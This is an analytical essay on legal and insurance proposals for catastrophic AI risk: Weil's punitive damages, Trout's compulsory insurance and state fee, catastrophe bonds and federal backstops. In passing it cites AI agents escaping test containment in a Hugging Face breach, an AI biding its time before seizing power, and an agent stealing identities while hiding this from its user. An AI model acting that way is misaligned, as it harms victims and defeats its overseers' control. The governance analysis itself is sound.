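The punitive award rises with the estimated probability of a catastrophe and falls with the estimated probability of the smaller accident. If each estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the award could be anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion.

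The larger awards bring back the judgment-proof problem that Weil set out to solve. He told AXRP in 2024 that liability policies topped out at around $10bn. If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* its cost, *q* the chance of the related accident and *y* the most that the developer and its insurers can pay, the award is collectable only when

*p·H / q ≤ y*

With *H* at $1 trillion and *y* at $10bn, the related accident has to be at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. The required ratio is far higher for human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which for eight billion people comes to $80,000 trillion. Weil's example is a system with a one in a million chance of causing extinction. The expected harm is $80bn, so even if a related accident were certain, the award would be eight times the largest insurance policy he had heard of.

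Weil might not mind a charge that no insurer will cover, even though it works more like a ban than a price. He says a company that believed it was running such a risk should wait six months for better tools to understand its model, and a possible $80bn bill is a good reason to wait.

Courts applying existing law would value the same event very differently. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that, on a strict reading of this rule, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He wants legislatures to change it.

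Compulsory insurance could turn a rare $1bn award into a premium of about $100 million a year, which a developer would notice long before any accident. This works only if the policy covers punitive damages. As the OpenAI case showed, California forbids insurers to pay some penalties, and some states also forbid them to pay punitive damages. In those states, the insurer in the hospital case would owe $50 million instead of $1.05bn, so it would have little reason to send inspectors to look for what could cause a catastrophe.

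### Precautions that have to reduce both risks

Weil uses the *E* terms to direct punitive damages to accidents that a developer could prevent with measures that also make a catastrophe less likely, rather than to every mistake an AI model makes. If the measures that halve a victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, *Eₚ* is 1. If they reduce the catastrophe risk by only 10%, *Eₚ* is 0.2. *Eₐ* is the average across all compensable harm.

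Suppose the developer also expects $5 million a year of claims from customers whose chatbot invented a refund policy, and that fixing this fault has no effect on the catastrophe. Expected compensable harm is now $10 million a year, half with an *E* of 1 and half with an *E* of 0, so the average is 0.5. The hospital's award is

*$100m · (50 / 10) · (1 / 0.5) = $1bn*

and the refund customers get no punitive damages. Without the *E* terms, the hospital would get only $500 million and the refund claims would carry the rest, so the developer would spend too much on correcting refunds and perhaps too little on containing its agents.

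The condition is weaker than it looks, because the formula uses only the ratio of *E* to its average. That ratio determines how the total damages are divided among victims, but doesn't reduce the total. If preventing escapes hardly reduced the catastrophe risk, with an *E* of 0.1 instead of 1, the average would fall to 0.05 and the hospital would still get $1bn.

Weil explains that this would do no harm if juries applied the formula perfectly. Suppose the developer patches the particular hole through which its agents escape, which halves the chance of an accident to 5% a year but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. Expected compensable harm also halves, so a jury using the formula would double the next award to $2 billion. The developer would still expect to pay $100 million a year in punitive damages, and could lower that only by making the catastrophe less likely or by eliminating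 compensable accidents altogether.

Real juries would find this difficult because they would have to notice that the developer had become better at preventing small accidents and charge it more for the next one. If a jury kept the award at $1bn, the developer would save $50 million a year from a patch that did nothing about the catastrophe. The $10bn ceiling has the same effect because the award can't rise any further once escapes are rarer than 1% a year. A developer that cut them to 0.1% would expect to pay $10 million a year instead of $100 million. Weil told AXRP that he worries about companies eliminating the compensable accidents and leaving the catastrophic risk in place.

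### Catastrophes without an earlier accident

Courts can award these punitive damages only if a smaller accident happens before a catastrophe. Weil (2024) acknowledges this limit of his proposal in *The limits of liability*. Developers who think a smaller accident is likely will take precautions even if it never happens, but punitive damages give developers no reason to be careful if they are confident that it won't.

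An AI system that wanted power and understood its situation would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Weil replies that many systems will be less patient or less capable. The one in the drug trial aims only to finish the trial, so the prospect of being caught later may not deter it. Another might defraud people to build up resources and get shut down halfway through an attempt to take control. He also argues that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure beforehand which kind it has built. But he admits that he doesn't know how often potential catastrophes would be associated with smaller accidents of a similar kind.

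The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is some evidence for Weil's view, since hundreds of agents misbehaved in a way that people noticed and survived. It also exposes a gap in his formula, which sets punitive damages by multiplying a victim's compensation. Neither of the lawsuits over the breach asks a court to compensate Hugging Face, so a jury would have had no compensation to multiply. The fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant did no harm to the public, so under Weil's rule the operator would have paid no punitive damages.

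### Can a jury estimate the risk of a catastrophe?

Weil suggests building the estimate from tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could take it and the chance that it would if it could. They would multiply these two chances by the harm, then add up the results for all the routes. The total is a minimum for *N*, because the evaluators won't have thought of every route. He names METR and a similar organisation, Apollo Research, as possible evaluators. Each side would bring its own experts, and the jury would choose between them.

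One of Weil's replies to people who think this is hopeless is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. That is true, but some policies need a more precise estimate than others. A precaution that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth requiring if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 500,000. A regulator who could only place that probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could still require the precaution with confidence, while a jury with the same doubt would have to choose between awards that differ by up to a factor of 100.

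Another reply is that a jury knows more than a regulator did, because it has seen how the system failed. Weil's formula limits how much this can help, because *N* is the risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer made its decision. The jury isn't supposed to raise that estimate merely because an accident followed. The accident can still suggest which routes the experts should study and show what the developer should have known.

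Weil also argues that juries needn't be accurate so long as their errors are random, since developers will respond to the average award. This argument fails if a developer can't afford the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $10bn and juries give $1bn half the time and $19bn the other half. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $10bn will pay $5.5bn on average.

A mechanical rule would reduce the guesswork. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed one that bases damages on how many items the accident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks the list is arbitrary and that many items, such as whether a system improves itself, don't have a yes-or-no answer. He would accept a better formula if a legislature enacted one.

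### The legal barriers to punitive damages

Courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil wants them even when the developer was careful, which would be a major change. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. Some precedents allow a high multiple, but in the drug trial the multiple is 200.

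The economic case for the change is old. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that punitive damages should make up for the occasions when an injurer escapes paying. Their argument doesn't require malice. Courts didn't adopt it, and Weil told AXRP that they are unlikely to listen to him if they ignored two much better-known scholars. Many judges and lawyers see punitive damages as society's condemnation of bad behaviour, which makes it strange to impose them on someone who took reasonable care.

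Weil places more hope in legislatures, which can drop the malice requirement by statute. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fairness to defendants. But he concedes that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes politicians will one day seriously consider banning the most powerful models, and that making developers pay for their risks will then look moderate.

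### Should liability come first?

In a 2024 article for *Lawfare*, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a smaller role. By Weil's account, they saw it as a "gap-filler" until the government regulated frontier AI properly. They thought tort law couldn't deal with very large harms, that courts would adapt too slowly, and that some developers would ignore the risk of lawsuits. They also worried that strict liability would discourage useful innovation.

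Because courts are slow, Weil proposes a statute that would settle the rules before any accident. He also proposes compulsory insurance to deal with reckless developers. Both require government to act first. The insurance requirement also needs officials who can judge how dangerous a model is, and Weil calls it "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. Liability and regulation are therefore closer than the title of his article suggests.

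They disagree more sharply about innovation. Suppose a model would earn its developer $0.5bn, bring other people $2bn of benefits and impose $1bn of expected harm. Society would gain a net $1.5bn, but under strict liability the developer would lose $0.5bn and wouldn't release it. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse the developer from paying for the harm. That works if the government pays the right subsidy to the right projects. He also argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas under negligence they need only use established ones.

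Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has since made a longer case for negligence, partly because negligence takes more account of benefits to outsiders. He would ease the victim's burden of proof. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He also objects to relying on lawsuits at all, because fear of them discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

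Punitive damages could make that worse. If a developer's own tests put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would rise from $1bn to $10bn. Weil's rule also counts what the developer should have known, which reduces the benefit of not testing. But the victim would have to prove what a test would have found if the developer had run it.

The developer may also get a better return from spending on lawyers than on engineers. Persuading a jury that the chance was 1 in 100,000 would save it $900 million. Trout proposed strict liability to fix the same problem in cyber insurance. But under Weil's punitive damages, the parties would argue about a probability instead of carelessness, with much more money at stake.

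Trout and Weil disagree about using the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI, which van der Merwe and his co-authors thought might be suitable. Trout defends the Act's liability cap as better for victims than unlimited liability that a company couldn't pay. Weil objects that the Act's approach compensates victims but does too little to prevent accidents. He argues that the public can take on the worst losses from nuclear reactors because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. His objection is strong against a cap alone, but it doesn't solve Trout's problem, because removing the cap doesn't give the developer any more money.

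Strict liability also depends on insurers being willing to cover it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect by greatly raising the cost of insurance. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would base the choice of liability rule on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue, who co-wrote the general case for insurers as regulators, rejects strict liability for AI financial advice because a market crash would hit every customer at once. By that test, the liable party could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the risk would be hard to insure.

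Weil acknowledges other limits of liability. It gives developers too little reason to fund safety research, since rivals share the benefit, so he also wants prizes and public funding. It can't address harms with no clear victim or cause, such as election interference. If one company publishes research that helps its rivals catch up with the leader, and the leader then neglects safety to stay ahead, no court will make the first company pay for the leader's accident. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules and keep their assets there. Governments can usually refuse to be sued, so liability would do little if they took over the AI companies. Weil adds elsewhere that a private developer may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers however much it stands to lose, and may need the government's help.

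### The bills in Rhode Island and New York

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, S 358, which would have made developers liable for some accidents that are nobody else's fault. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would instead have to show that the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human did it and that the user couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

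A press release from the Rhode Island General Assembly quotes Weil calling the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* objected that the bill could make a developer liable even if it had taken considerable care, which is what the bill was meant to do. The bill died in June 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (*RI S0358*, 2025).

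Four Rhode Island representatives introduced a similar bill, H 8052, in February 2026. The bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system's conduct would count as negligence, a deliberate wrong or a crime in an adult human. Developers couldn't escape liability by arguing that an AI system has no mental states. In written testimony, Christopher Gilrein (2026) of TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators that the rule would make the state a national outlier and that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. BillTrack50 reports that a committee held the bill for further study in March.

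The bill is milder than Gilrein's objection suggests. A developer has a complete defence if its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The defence also applies to claims under existing law, so a developer that trained a model carelessly could escape a negligence claim it might lose today, provided the model behaved as well as a careful person would have. The bill doesn't apply when the user intended the harm, so it wouldn't cover a terrorist's use of a model to build a weapon. Both of its defences refer to a "covered model", which the bill never defines.

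A comparable bill in the New York State Assembly, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would protect people who weren't using the model and apply to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the bill, which was in committee in January 2026.

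H 8052 omits the two parts of Weil's proposal that deal with catastrophes, mandatory insurance and punitive damages. If it covered the hospital accident, the developer in the example would expect to pay $5 million a year, compared with $105 million under Weil's full proposal.

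## Cristian Trout's proposal: compulsory catastrophe insurance for a few developers

Trout wants the law to make the few companies that train the most capable AI models insure against catastrophes, without allowing them to self-insure. He expects the requirement to create one specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. It would have enough money at risk to justify hiring its own engineers, and it could refuse to cover a dangerous company. Trout relies on this insurer to make developers careful, whereas Weil, who also wants compulsory insurance, relies mainly on the size of the damages.

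Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from his proposal because a new catastrophe insurer would need the kind of standards, audits and risk models that the company develops. He states that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the research.

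### Who would be liable, and for what

In 2024 Trout proposed a special liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the way the system failed, the type of threat (a biological weapon, for example) or the people and infrastructure affected. The model's developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it.

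Because of the words "easily could have", Trout's proposal also covers near-disasters. If a court decided that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could easily have done catastrophic damage, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But it would recover only its losses, which were apparently small. Under Weil's proposal, OpenAI would also pay punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. Trout proposes nothing similar.

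Trout puts the liability on developers because he thinks they can reduce the risk most cheaply, especially as models act more independently and customers understand less about them. Making developers exclusively liable saves insurance capacity, as exclusive liability does for reactors. However, a power company that carelessly connected a model to its control systems would owe nothing to the people it left without electricity. Trout accepts that such operators can prevent some harm, but he expects their role to shrink.

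Trout's reasoning for a liability cap suited the start-ups of 2024 better than it suits today's most valuable developers. He defends the nuclear cap on the grounds that bankruptcy would limit the payment anyway, but this holds only if the cap is well above what the company could pay. He also thought that raising the cap for AI developers much beyond about $200bn would make them do less without making them more careful. If a company as valuable as Anthropic could raise $500bn after an accident, however, a $200bn cap would spare it up to $300bn of damages it was able to pay.

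A cap set well above such a company's wealth would not help insurers either, because it would far exceed what they could cover. Trout wanted the cap partly to keep the risk insurable, but for the richest developers it can no longer serve both its purposes.

### The mandate he wants and the one he rejects

In the 2025 version, Trout focuses on the insurance requirement and generally assumes existing liability law, though he still thinks insurance works better under strict liability. He compares two ways of writing the requirement.

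| | Trout's mandate | The mandate he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to insure | A few frontier developers | Many developers and the businesses that use their models |
| Harms covered | Specific catastrophes | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents |
| Policy limit | About $2bn or more | About $100m |
| Infrastructure failures and mass-casualty weapons | Insurers must cover them | Insurers may exclude them |
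| Who may provide the cover | Highly rated insurers, but no captives | Almost any insurer, including captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete. They would sell small policies, keep prices down to win customers, and use the claims they receive to work out what to charge. This is a sensible way to learn about risks such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but a poor way to learn about catastrophes, which insurers would probably exclude if they could. A person in the industry told Trout that even if the law required insurers to cover catastrophes, the best to hope for was a working group, and at worst the job would be given to someone who was already busy.

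The narrow mandate gives the insurer more to lose. Halving a 1% yearly chance of a full payout saves an insurer an average of $0.5 million a year on a $100 million policy and $10 million on a $2 billion policy. The larger saving would pay for some good engineers, but it is far less than the $300 million precaution in the earlier worked example. A single compulsory insurer could still demand that precaution, since the developer couldn't switch to a rival, but it would have little financial reason to.

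Trout also wants the insurer to have a rating of A or better from AM Best, an agency that judges whether insurers can pay claims. The rating should help the insurer resist pressure from developers to charge too little. The mandate could require regular exercises, like those in the terrorism insurance program, to look for new threats.

The ban on captives matters most for the largest companies. Google and Microsoft already own captives, and if allowed to use them, they could meet the requirement by moving money around inside the company. A captive would share its parent's optimism and interest in winning the race. It would also have less to fear from a poor rating, because it has no outside customers to lose. With the richest companies insuring themselves, Trout argues, smaller developers would face very high prices or find no cover at all.

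A complete ban may go further than necessary, because a captive that had to pass most of its risk to outside reinsurers would give them their own reasons to inspect the developer. But Trout's price figures suggest that few reinsurers would be willing to take on that risk.

### What insurers would charge

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. Cyber policies usually cost between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit, and American reactor operators pay about 0.3% for their liability cover. If an insurer planned to pay out half its premiums in claims, a price of 6% to 10% would cover one full payout every 20 to 33 years. Insurers could charge this much even if they expected catastrophes less often, because they charge extra for risks they don't understand.

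Trout thinks the ordinary market would not offer cover much above $500 million. His $2 billion mandate therefore requires at least four times what he expects insurers to sell willingly. He sees this partly as an opportunity, because it would push the industry towards a dedicated insurer.

Trout prefers a mutual, which the developers would own. It would return any surplus to them, so cover should cost less, and it could borrow their engineers. If the developers couldn't agree to form one, the government could make ordinary insurers provide the cover through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects that to be more expensive and to put less money into safety research. In his 2026 article, he suggests trying a voluntary mutual first and making cover compulsory only if that fails.

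Trout thinks the most any company can insure commercially is about $20bn. That would cover about a fifth of the cost of a $100bn AI accident. The largest single property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are for a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital, but they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they cover.

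### Why insure a company that can pay?

The 2024 proposal relied heavily on the judgment-proof problem. By 2025 Trout had changed his mind about its importance. He asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20bn bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could. He thought many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300bn and $60bn.

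Anthropic's valuation in 2026 was at least 25 times that, and even after the 95% fall imagined earlier, the company would be worth $75bn. It might have trouble raising cash quickly with its models shut down, so victims might not be paid in full. But a $2bn policy would add very little to what it could pay or to what it stood to lose.

Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash for a major accident. If he is right, $2bn of insurance has to change their behaviour through the conditions the insurer sets, not by putting more money at stake. The case for it then rests on competition, shared research and overconfidence.

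Competition gives a developer little reward for preventing a rare catastrophe, and time spent on prevention may let rivals get ahead. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or finished them after releasing the model. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples in the question included biased decisions, about as many researchers wanted more priority for safety research, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The effect of a change in wording is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the survey recorded what researchers wanted rather than what companies spent.

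The argument about shared research is stronger. Suppose five developers each have a $2 billion policy and a 1% chance each year of claiming the full amount, and that a research programme costing $40 million a year would halve that chance for all of them. An insurer of one developer wouldn't pay for the programme, because it would save only $10 million a year, but a mutual covering all five would, because it would save $50 million. Trout doesn't expect the mutual to fund entirely new ways of building AI, because these wouldn't make the models it already covers any safer.

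Overconfidence is a problem even among people who mean well. The developer most willing to release a powerful model is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

*1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%*

If each developer also had to convince an insurer that independently made the same mistake one time in ten, the chance would fall to about 5%. The insurer helps here because it can refuse coverage, and its policy limit hardly matters. A licensing agency could have the same power to refuse. The choice between them depends on which would judge the models better and which would find it easier to refuse.

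### Would a mutual go easy on its owners?

A mutual's board would represent the companies it was supposed to restrain. Trout replies that no single company would control the board, and that mutuals have the best record of any type of insurer at reducing harm. His main example is the nuclear operators' mutual. He notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals can be good at reducing harm.

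But companies with a shared reputation may also protect it by keeping quiet, as one of Trout's own stories about the nuclear industry shows. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer after the accident, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle before the public learned more. Trout tells the story to show that the operators knew they shared a reputation.

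Sharing the financial risk would do little to discipline the members. If five developers split a $2bn payout equally, each would lose $400 million, or about 0.03% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. They would have more to fear from a public backlash that closed the whole industry. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so they might agree on safety rules that slow none of them down. They might also hesitate to show unreleased models to inspectors on loan from a rival.

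Existing negligence law would make this worse. Trout warns that it gives a monopoly insurer less reason to raise the industry's standard of care, and his mutual would almost certainly be a monopoly. The mutual therefore needs the strict liability of his 2024 proposal more than he acknowledges in the 2025 version.

Competition law could also limit the mutual's power to exclude a developer, which is its strongest threat. A 1945 federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, shields insurers from much antitrust law but still forbids boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude developers arbitrarily. This protects newcomers from established companies. But a developer refused on safety grounds could claim that its rivals were trying to shut it out, and the mutual might insure it to avoid a lawsuit.

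A joint underwriting association would not have these conflicts, because insurers would fund it and make up its board. Trout ranks it second because it would have less expertise and worse relations with developers. Someone who worries mainly about leniency could reasonably rank it first.

### Lobbying, newcomers and a halt to development

An insurer can also cut its losses by persuading legislators and judges to limit liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. These points are fairly reassuring about ordinary insurers. A mutual would represent the AI developers themselves, but they already lobby against liability without one.

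A shortage of insurance is a more immediate problem. If the mandate took effect before a mutual or an association was ready, frontier development would have to stop. Trout calls that a "pyrrhic victory", though people who think the models are too dangerous to build might welcome it. To avoid a halt, the developers would have to put up capital at the start, because at his prices the first year's premiums from five companies would cover at most half of one full claim.

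The mandate could also protect the leading companies from competition. A newcomer at the frontier would need the same $2bn policy as a company with a hundred times its revenue. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity. This would help newcomers, but activity is a poor measure of the danger from a model that escapes during testing.

Trout concedes that successful private oversight might discourage the government from building its own expertise. CSIS raises a related concern, that insurers' standards reflect how much risk a few unelected managers of capital are willing to take, but responds that federal law often arrives too late or not at all. Trout argues that the threat of government action can keep private oversight effective, as it did in the nuclear industry. But a threat from an agency that doesn't understand the technology wouldn't be credible, so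 his insurer would need a capable public agency beside it.

### A state insurer that charges for danger

When a disaster exceeds the limits of private insurance, the government usually ends up paying, whether or not it promised to. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government should at least charge for this. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers.

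The fee would depend on the expected harm. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely it was. If the experts put the chance that a training run would cause a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. In the earlier example, Weil's punitive damages would cost the developer the same on average, but the developer would pay Trout's fee before the training run, and no jury would have to set it. Trout thinks developers would respond better to a known fee than to a possible lawsuit.

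The survey would include the developers, because they know most about their own models. They would also have a reason to understate the risk. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Their reward for the answer depends on

*log(x / y)*

where *x* is the share of people who gave that answer and *y* is the average share that respondents predicted (a geometric mean). Suppose 30% of the experts say the risk is above 1 in 1,000, but the average prediction was 20%. Those experts score log(1.5), or about 0.41, and those who chose the only other answer score log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so they can expect an honest answer to beat the group's prediction.

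This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore fill most of the survey with independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Ignoring those answers would remove the developer's reason to understate its own risk, but not its reason to exaggerate its rivals' risk. The method also rewards sincerity but can't check accuracy, so it wouldn't correct a mistaken estimate that every expert believed.

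The fee may also fail to reward a careful developer. Trout criticises the fees that the government charged nuclear operators for its cover, because they depended on a plant's maximum power output and gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. His own fee would vary with effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the training method), and his sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained on a given amount. Two developers that used the same amount could therefore pay the same fee even if only one had good security. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer separately.

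Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would top up each project until its total reached the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing to a single developer's contribution of $4 million. The formula gives more money to research that several companies find useful, which they tend to underfund. However, a company could also draw a larger subsidy by splitting its contribution among friends. Trout acknowledges that both quadratic financing and the survey method need more testing.

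### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers transfer the risk to investors through bonds. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which issues a bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

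The bond has to state exactly what counts as a disaster. Their article for AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Closely matches what the developer owes | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Quick payment | It is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe |
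| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set level | No dispute over which company was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

They suggest combining them, for instance by setting the money aside when a measurable failure occurs and paying it out once a court finds the developer liable. A measurable event may not be enough. In the Hugging Face breach, a bond that paid whenever agents escaped from a test would have paid for an accident that did little damage.

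To reward safety, each developer's surcharge would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. The index doesn't exist yet, but Reti and Weil hope that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could supply the material for it. The evaluators would inspect the developers, and investors would mostly rely on the evaluators' scores.

The sums are small compared with Trout's $20bn ceiling. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so cover would cost 10% to 14% of its value a year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would buy between $350 million and $500 million of shared cover. Ordinary insurers might already provide a few hundred million dollars of cover to a single developer at 6% to 10%. Even if the market grew to $5bn, as Reti and Weil think it could, it would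 add only a quarter to Trout's ceiling.

Investors also have a reason to dislike these bonds, because an AI catastrophe would probably sink the shares of AI companies and they would lose on both at once. A hurricane does little to the stock market. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors disliked the timing of the losses or didn't trust the trigger.

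### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, and introduce it in stages. It has in mind losses that hit thousands of companies together because they all depend on the same model. It argues that none of this can work until insurers have data on how often AI systems fail and what the failures cost, so it wants a national database of AI incidents. CSIS mainly aims to help American businesses adopt AI, and a backstop could do that without making the models safer. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* offers the terrorism insurance program as another model. That program helped to restore insurance cover but gave building owners little reason to improve security.

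Trout and colleagues want the government to ask for something in return for its promise. It has bargaining power if it makes the promise before a disaster, and could demand better security, more disclosure or a contribution to the cost. They point out that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a small net profit. That is encouraging, but the government has never had to pay for an accident on the scale the scheme exists to cover.

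*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can let companies keep their profits while the public bears the losses, and could start a race to the bottom in regulation. The danger is greater with rich developers. Suppose a company could pay for a $100bn accident by selling shares, but a free state backstop covered everything above $20bn. The backstop would save the company's shareholders $80bn. A backstop could avoid this by paying victims promptly and then recovering the money from the developer for as long as the developer could pay.

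### Losses that no payout can repair

Nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction, and Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover it. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely. Strong security around a model may do this. But an insurer with a $2bn limit would lose the same amount in a much smaller disaster, so it has no financial reason to prefer precautions that prevent extinction.

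The state insurer is the only one of these schemes that puts a price on extinction directly. Trout recognises that a government couldn't pay out after an extinction either, and describes the fee as in effect a tax on danger. At the value of life in Weil's example, the fee for a one in a million chance of extinction would be $80bn per training run. The fee would then work much like a ban, as Weil's punitive damages would, and it would depend on a survey whose results nobody could check against experience.

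Reti and Weil say in AI Frontiers that their bonds would make extinction less likely, because safer developers would pay less. The market price alone wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, since investors have no reason to ask for extra interest that nobody would be left to spend. Only the safety index could take that risk into account. A federal backstop also pays after the event, so it could reduce the risk only through the safety conditions the government attached to it.

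## How much oversight the premiums would pay for

Trout's mandate would raise far more money than governments now spend on testing frontier AI, but little of it would go to inspectors. At his prices of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, a developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year for $2 billion of coverage, and five developers would together pay $600 million to $1 billion. The insurer would hold most of that against future claims. If it spent 5% of the premiums on loss control, it would have $30 million to $50 million a year for engineers, tests and safety research.

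The 5% is a guess. The closest evidence is the 1981 study of nuclear premiums, in which expenses were 30% of the liability insurers' premiums. An insurer's expenses normally include sales staff, administrators and lawyers as well as engineers, so 30% is best treated as an upper limit on the share spent on oversight. That limit would be between $180 million and $300 million.

### Where the rest of the premium goes

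Suppose one insurer covers all five developers, and each has a 1% chance per year of claiming its full $2 billion. Expected claims are $100 million a year. But the developers could all claim in the same year if their models shared a fault, so a cautious insurer would want the whole $10 billion available. Part of that comes from premiums and the rest from investors, who want an extra 5% a year on the money they provide, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 buildings.

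| Price, as a share of the limit | Premiums | Expected claims | Investors' extra return | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $600m | $100m | $470m | $30m |
| 8% | $800m | $100m | $460m | $240m |
| 10% | $1bn | $100m | $450m | $450m |

At the lowest price, the insurer could spend $30 million on loss control only if it had no other costs. A large reinsurer could hold less capital because hurricanes and AI accidents rarely happen together, but an insurer that covered only AI developers would have no unrelated risks to balance against them.

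The price is extrapolated from much smaller policies, and nobody has quoted a price for $2bn. Trout warns that insurers who don't refuse may ask for more than 10% of the limit, whereas technology companies usually pay 0.3% to 3% to insure against professional errors. The top slice of a large policy normally costs less per dollar than the bottom slice, because a loss has to use up the bottom first. That would lower the average price, but a shortage of willing investors would raise it. If the true price were half or double Trout's, 5% would yield between $15 million and $100 million.

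The amount an insurer would be willing to spend on inspections also depends on how dangerous it already believes the models are. As in the earlier example of shared research, halving a 1% risk for all five developers would save it $50 million a year, so it would pay at most about $30 million to $50 million for a very successful programme. If it thought the risk was 0.1%, the same programme would save it only $5 million a year.

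### What public agencies have to spend

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, or a little under $90 million. Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the body that is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules on general-purpose models, started with about €46.5 million, or roughly $50 million. An insurer with $30 million to $50 million would have several times the US allotment and perhaps half the British budget. The agencies also write standards and advise ministers, so the insurer would probably compare more favorably on money for inspection alone.

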